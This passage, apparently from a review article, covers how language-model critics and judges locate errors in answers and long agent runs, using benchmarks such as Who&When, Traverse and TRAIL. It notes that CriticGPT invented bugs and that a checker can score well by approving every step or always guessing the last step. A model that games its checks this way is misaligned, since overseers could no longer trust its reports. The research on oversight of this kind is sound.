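where $\bar q_k$ is the average change over the answer. Suppose an answer has five tokens with changes of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The third token gets a weight of 2 and each of the others 0.75. An advantage of −1 then becomes −2 at the third token and −0.75 elsewhere, so the other tokens still take some blame. The method adds up these credits over all the rewards.

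Weighting credit within each answer raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on database queries to 73.2%, from 71.6% with uniform credit. Shuffling the weights within each answer reduced accuracy to 71.0%, so their positions mattered. Using one set of weights for all the rewards gave 72.6%. Training steps took 10% to 20% longer.

Zhai and colleagues also checked the locations directly, using instructions whose checkers read a known part of the answer. When an answer followed an instruction, that part held about 10% to 12% of the tokens but 28% to 33% of the total change. When something was missing, the change tended to appear where it should have been, so the method can locate some omissions, which highlighting cannot do. For instance, if an answer lacked required quotation marks, the opening token stood out.

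However, the weights measure relevance, not blame. They are always positive, and the checker determines whether the credit is positive or negative. The method also needs information that a developer can write into the prompt. The experiments did not include criteria judged by a language model.

### Finding the first mistake in an agent's run

The methods above depend on how well a model can find faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's tests of CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. Contractors planted bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers had known errors to test for. CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also invented some. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

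Agents now produce records much longer than a single piece of code. A run may include more than a hundred steps, such as running commands and editing files, and an early mistake can affect every later step. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which people had marked the first mistake. In software tasks, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong step. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

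Several benchmarks test whether models can find the faulty step. In Who&When, the model must identify which agent in a team made the decisive error, and at which step. In Traverse, which Rahman and colleagues built from their data, it must find the first mistake. TRAIL contains 148 recorded runs in which people marked 841 errors. The table gives strong results from 2026.

| Test | Measure | Result |
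|---|---|---|
| Who&When, runs by automatically designed teams | Exact step | 46.0% |
| Who&When, runs by hand-designed teams | Exact step | 29.1% |
| Traverse, software | Exact first mistake | 26.8% |
| Traverse, computer use | Exact first mistake | 32.3% |
| TRAIL, information gathering | Marked error steps found | 73% |
| TRAIL, software | Marked error steps found | 43% |

The Who&When results come from *FALAT* (2026), a method that traces how steps depend on one another. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a similar average of 34.1% on its own test suite, and 24.4% on software runs that averaged about 120 steps. The Traverse figures are for the best of six general-purpose models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are probably out of date.

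*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) reports the TRAIL results for Sauron, a system that checks each claim about a run against the record before using it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found many of the marked steps, but it named both the right step and the right kind of error for only 44% of the errors in information gathering and 10% in software. The measure does not count false alarms, so a system can score higher by reporting more steps.

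A high score can also come from always guessing the same position. *RecordRoute* (2026) trained a model to find faulty steps and tested it on types of agent system absent from its training data. The model found the exact step in 49.0% of runs, but always choosing the last step would have been right in 49.4%. Such guessing works much less well on TRAIL, where the best fixed position is right in only 10% of information-gathering runs and 3% of software runs, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

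Training on marked mistakes seems to help. Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model that Rahman and colleagues trained on such data, located first mistakes better than much larger general models. When it chose among several attempts at each computer task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. But in about 43% of failed runs, the problem built up gradually, so there was no single step to find.

### What users notice and models miss

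Users sometimes point out faults that models cannot find. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also collected complaints from real conversations and kept those that would apply to anyone asking the same question. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it did not. These figures are rough because the automatic labels for whether a problem was resolved agreed only weakly with human checks (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors).

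For planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only with feedback, the researchers then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the fixed answer and the one that still contained the error. It preferred the fixed answer only 54.6% of the time, counting ties as failures. For the real complaints, the figure was 34%.

Yet the same judge preferred the original answer to the corrupted one at least 96.6% of the time. Those pairs differed in little besides the planted error, while the two revised answers also differed in style and other details, which may have hidden the remaining error. The 54.6% figure also covers only errors that Gemini 3 Flash could not fix on its own, which are probably harder to notice.

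If a model lacks the knowledge to correct an error, it may also fail to recognise the correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found more evidence for this when Gemini 3 Flash judged another model's revisions. Gemini chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but 72.2% of the time for those it could fix only with feedback. A developer who uses a model to decide whether user feedback improved an answer may therefore discard the most useful feedback.

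### The risk of blaming the wrong passage

A confident critique can wrongly fault a correct passage, and local training then penalises that passage directly. Li and colleagues measured the effect of such labelling errors by deliberately changing BALTO's labels. The combined score for accuracy and information was 53.6 with the normal labels. It fell to 48.7 when they removed the penalty from 20% of the wrong tokens, and to 33.2 when they marked 20% of the supported tokens as wrong.

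Correct tokens greatly outnumber wrong ones, so the same error rate produces many more false penalties than missed errors, even if one false penalty does no more harm than one missed error. Suppose an answer has five wrong tokens and 50 supported ones. Missing 20% of the errors removes one penalty. Mislabelling 20% of the supported tokens adds ten, so even if all five errors are caught, two thirds of the penalties fall on correct text.

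Fact checkers sometimes flag supported claims as unsupported. When people reviewed BALTO's checker on 90 examples, they found that it caught 92.4% of the unsupported claims, but only 81.3% of the claims it flagged were unsupported.

Training can also encourage a checker to make mistakes. Most steps in an agent's run are correct, so a checker can do well by approving every step. If its reward were the average of the share of correct steps it approves and the share of wrong steps it catches, approving every step would earn 0.5. Rahman and colleagues multiply the two shares instead, so a checker that approves or rejects every step of a failed run earns nothing for those steps.

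A test with planted errors can measure both missed errors and false alarms if it includes clean copies. Earlier tests had used planted errors to measure how often human judges miss a false fact. Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs of agent runs, each with one clean version and one containing a planted fault. The judge Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. A simpler judge that used the same model and read the full record caught 84% and raised false alarms on 13%.

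When faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if a judge wrongly flags only 2% of fault-free runs. If one run in 100 had a fault, Sauron would correctly flag about one run and wrongly flag about two, so two thirds of its alarms would be false, compared with about 94% of the simpler judge's. If half the runs had faults, only 2% of Sauron's alarms would be false.

A planted error also has to be a real error, or a critic that ignores a harmless change will appear to have missed one. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people check some of their planted errors, 92.2% of the changes to answers on difficult questions had made them wrong, but only 59.4% of the changes to creative writing had. The Who&When Pro benchmark, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, avoids harmless changes by planting errors in successful agent runs and keeping only those that cause the run to fail. This makes the cause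 of each failure clear, but it leaves out mistakes from which the agent recovers.
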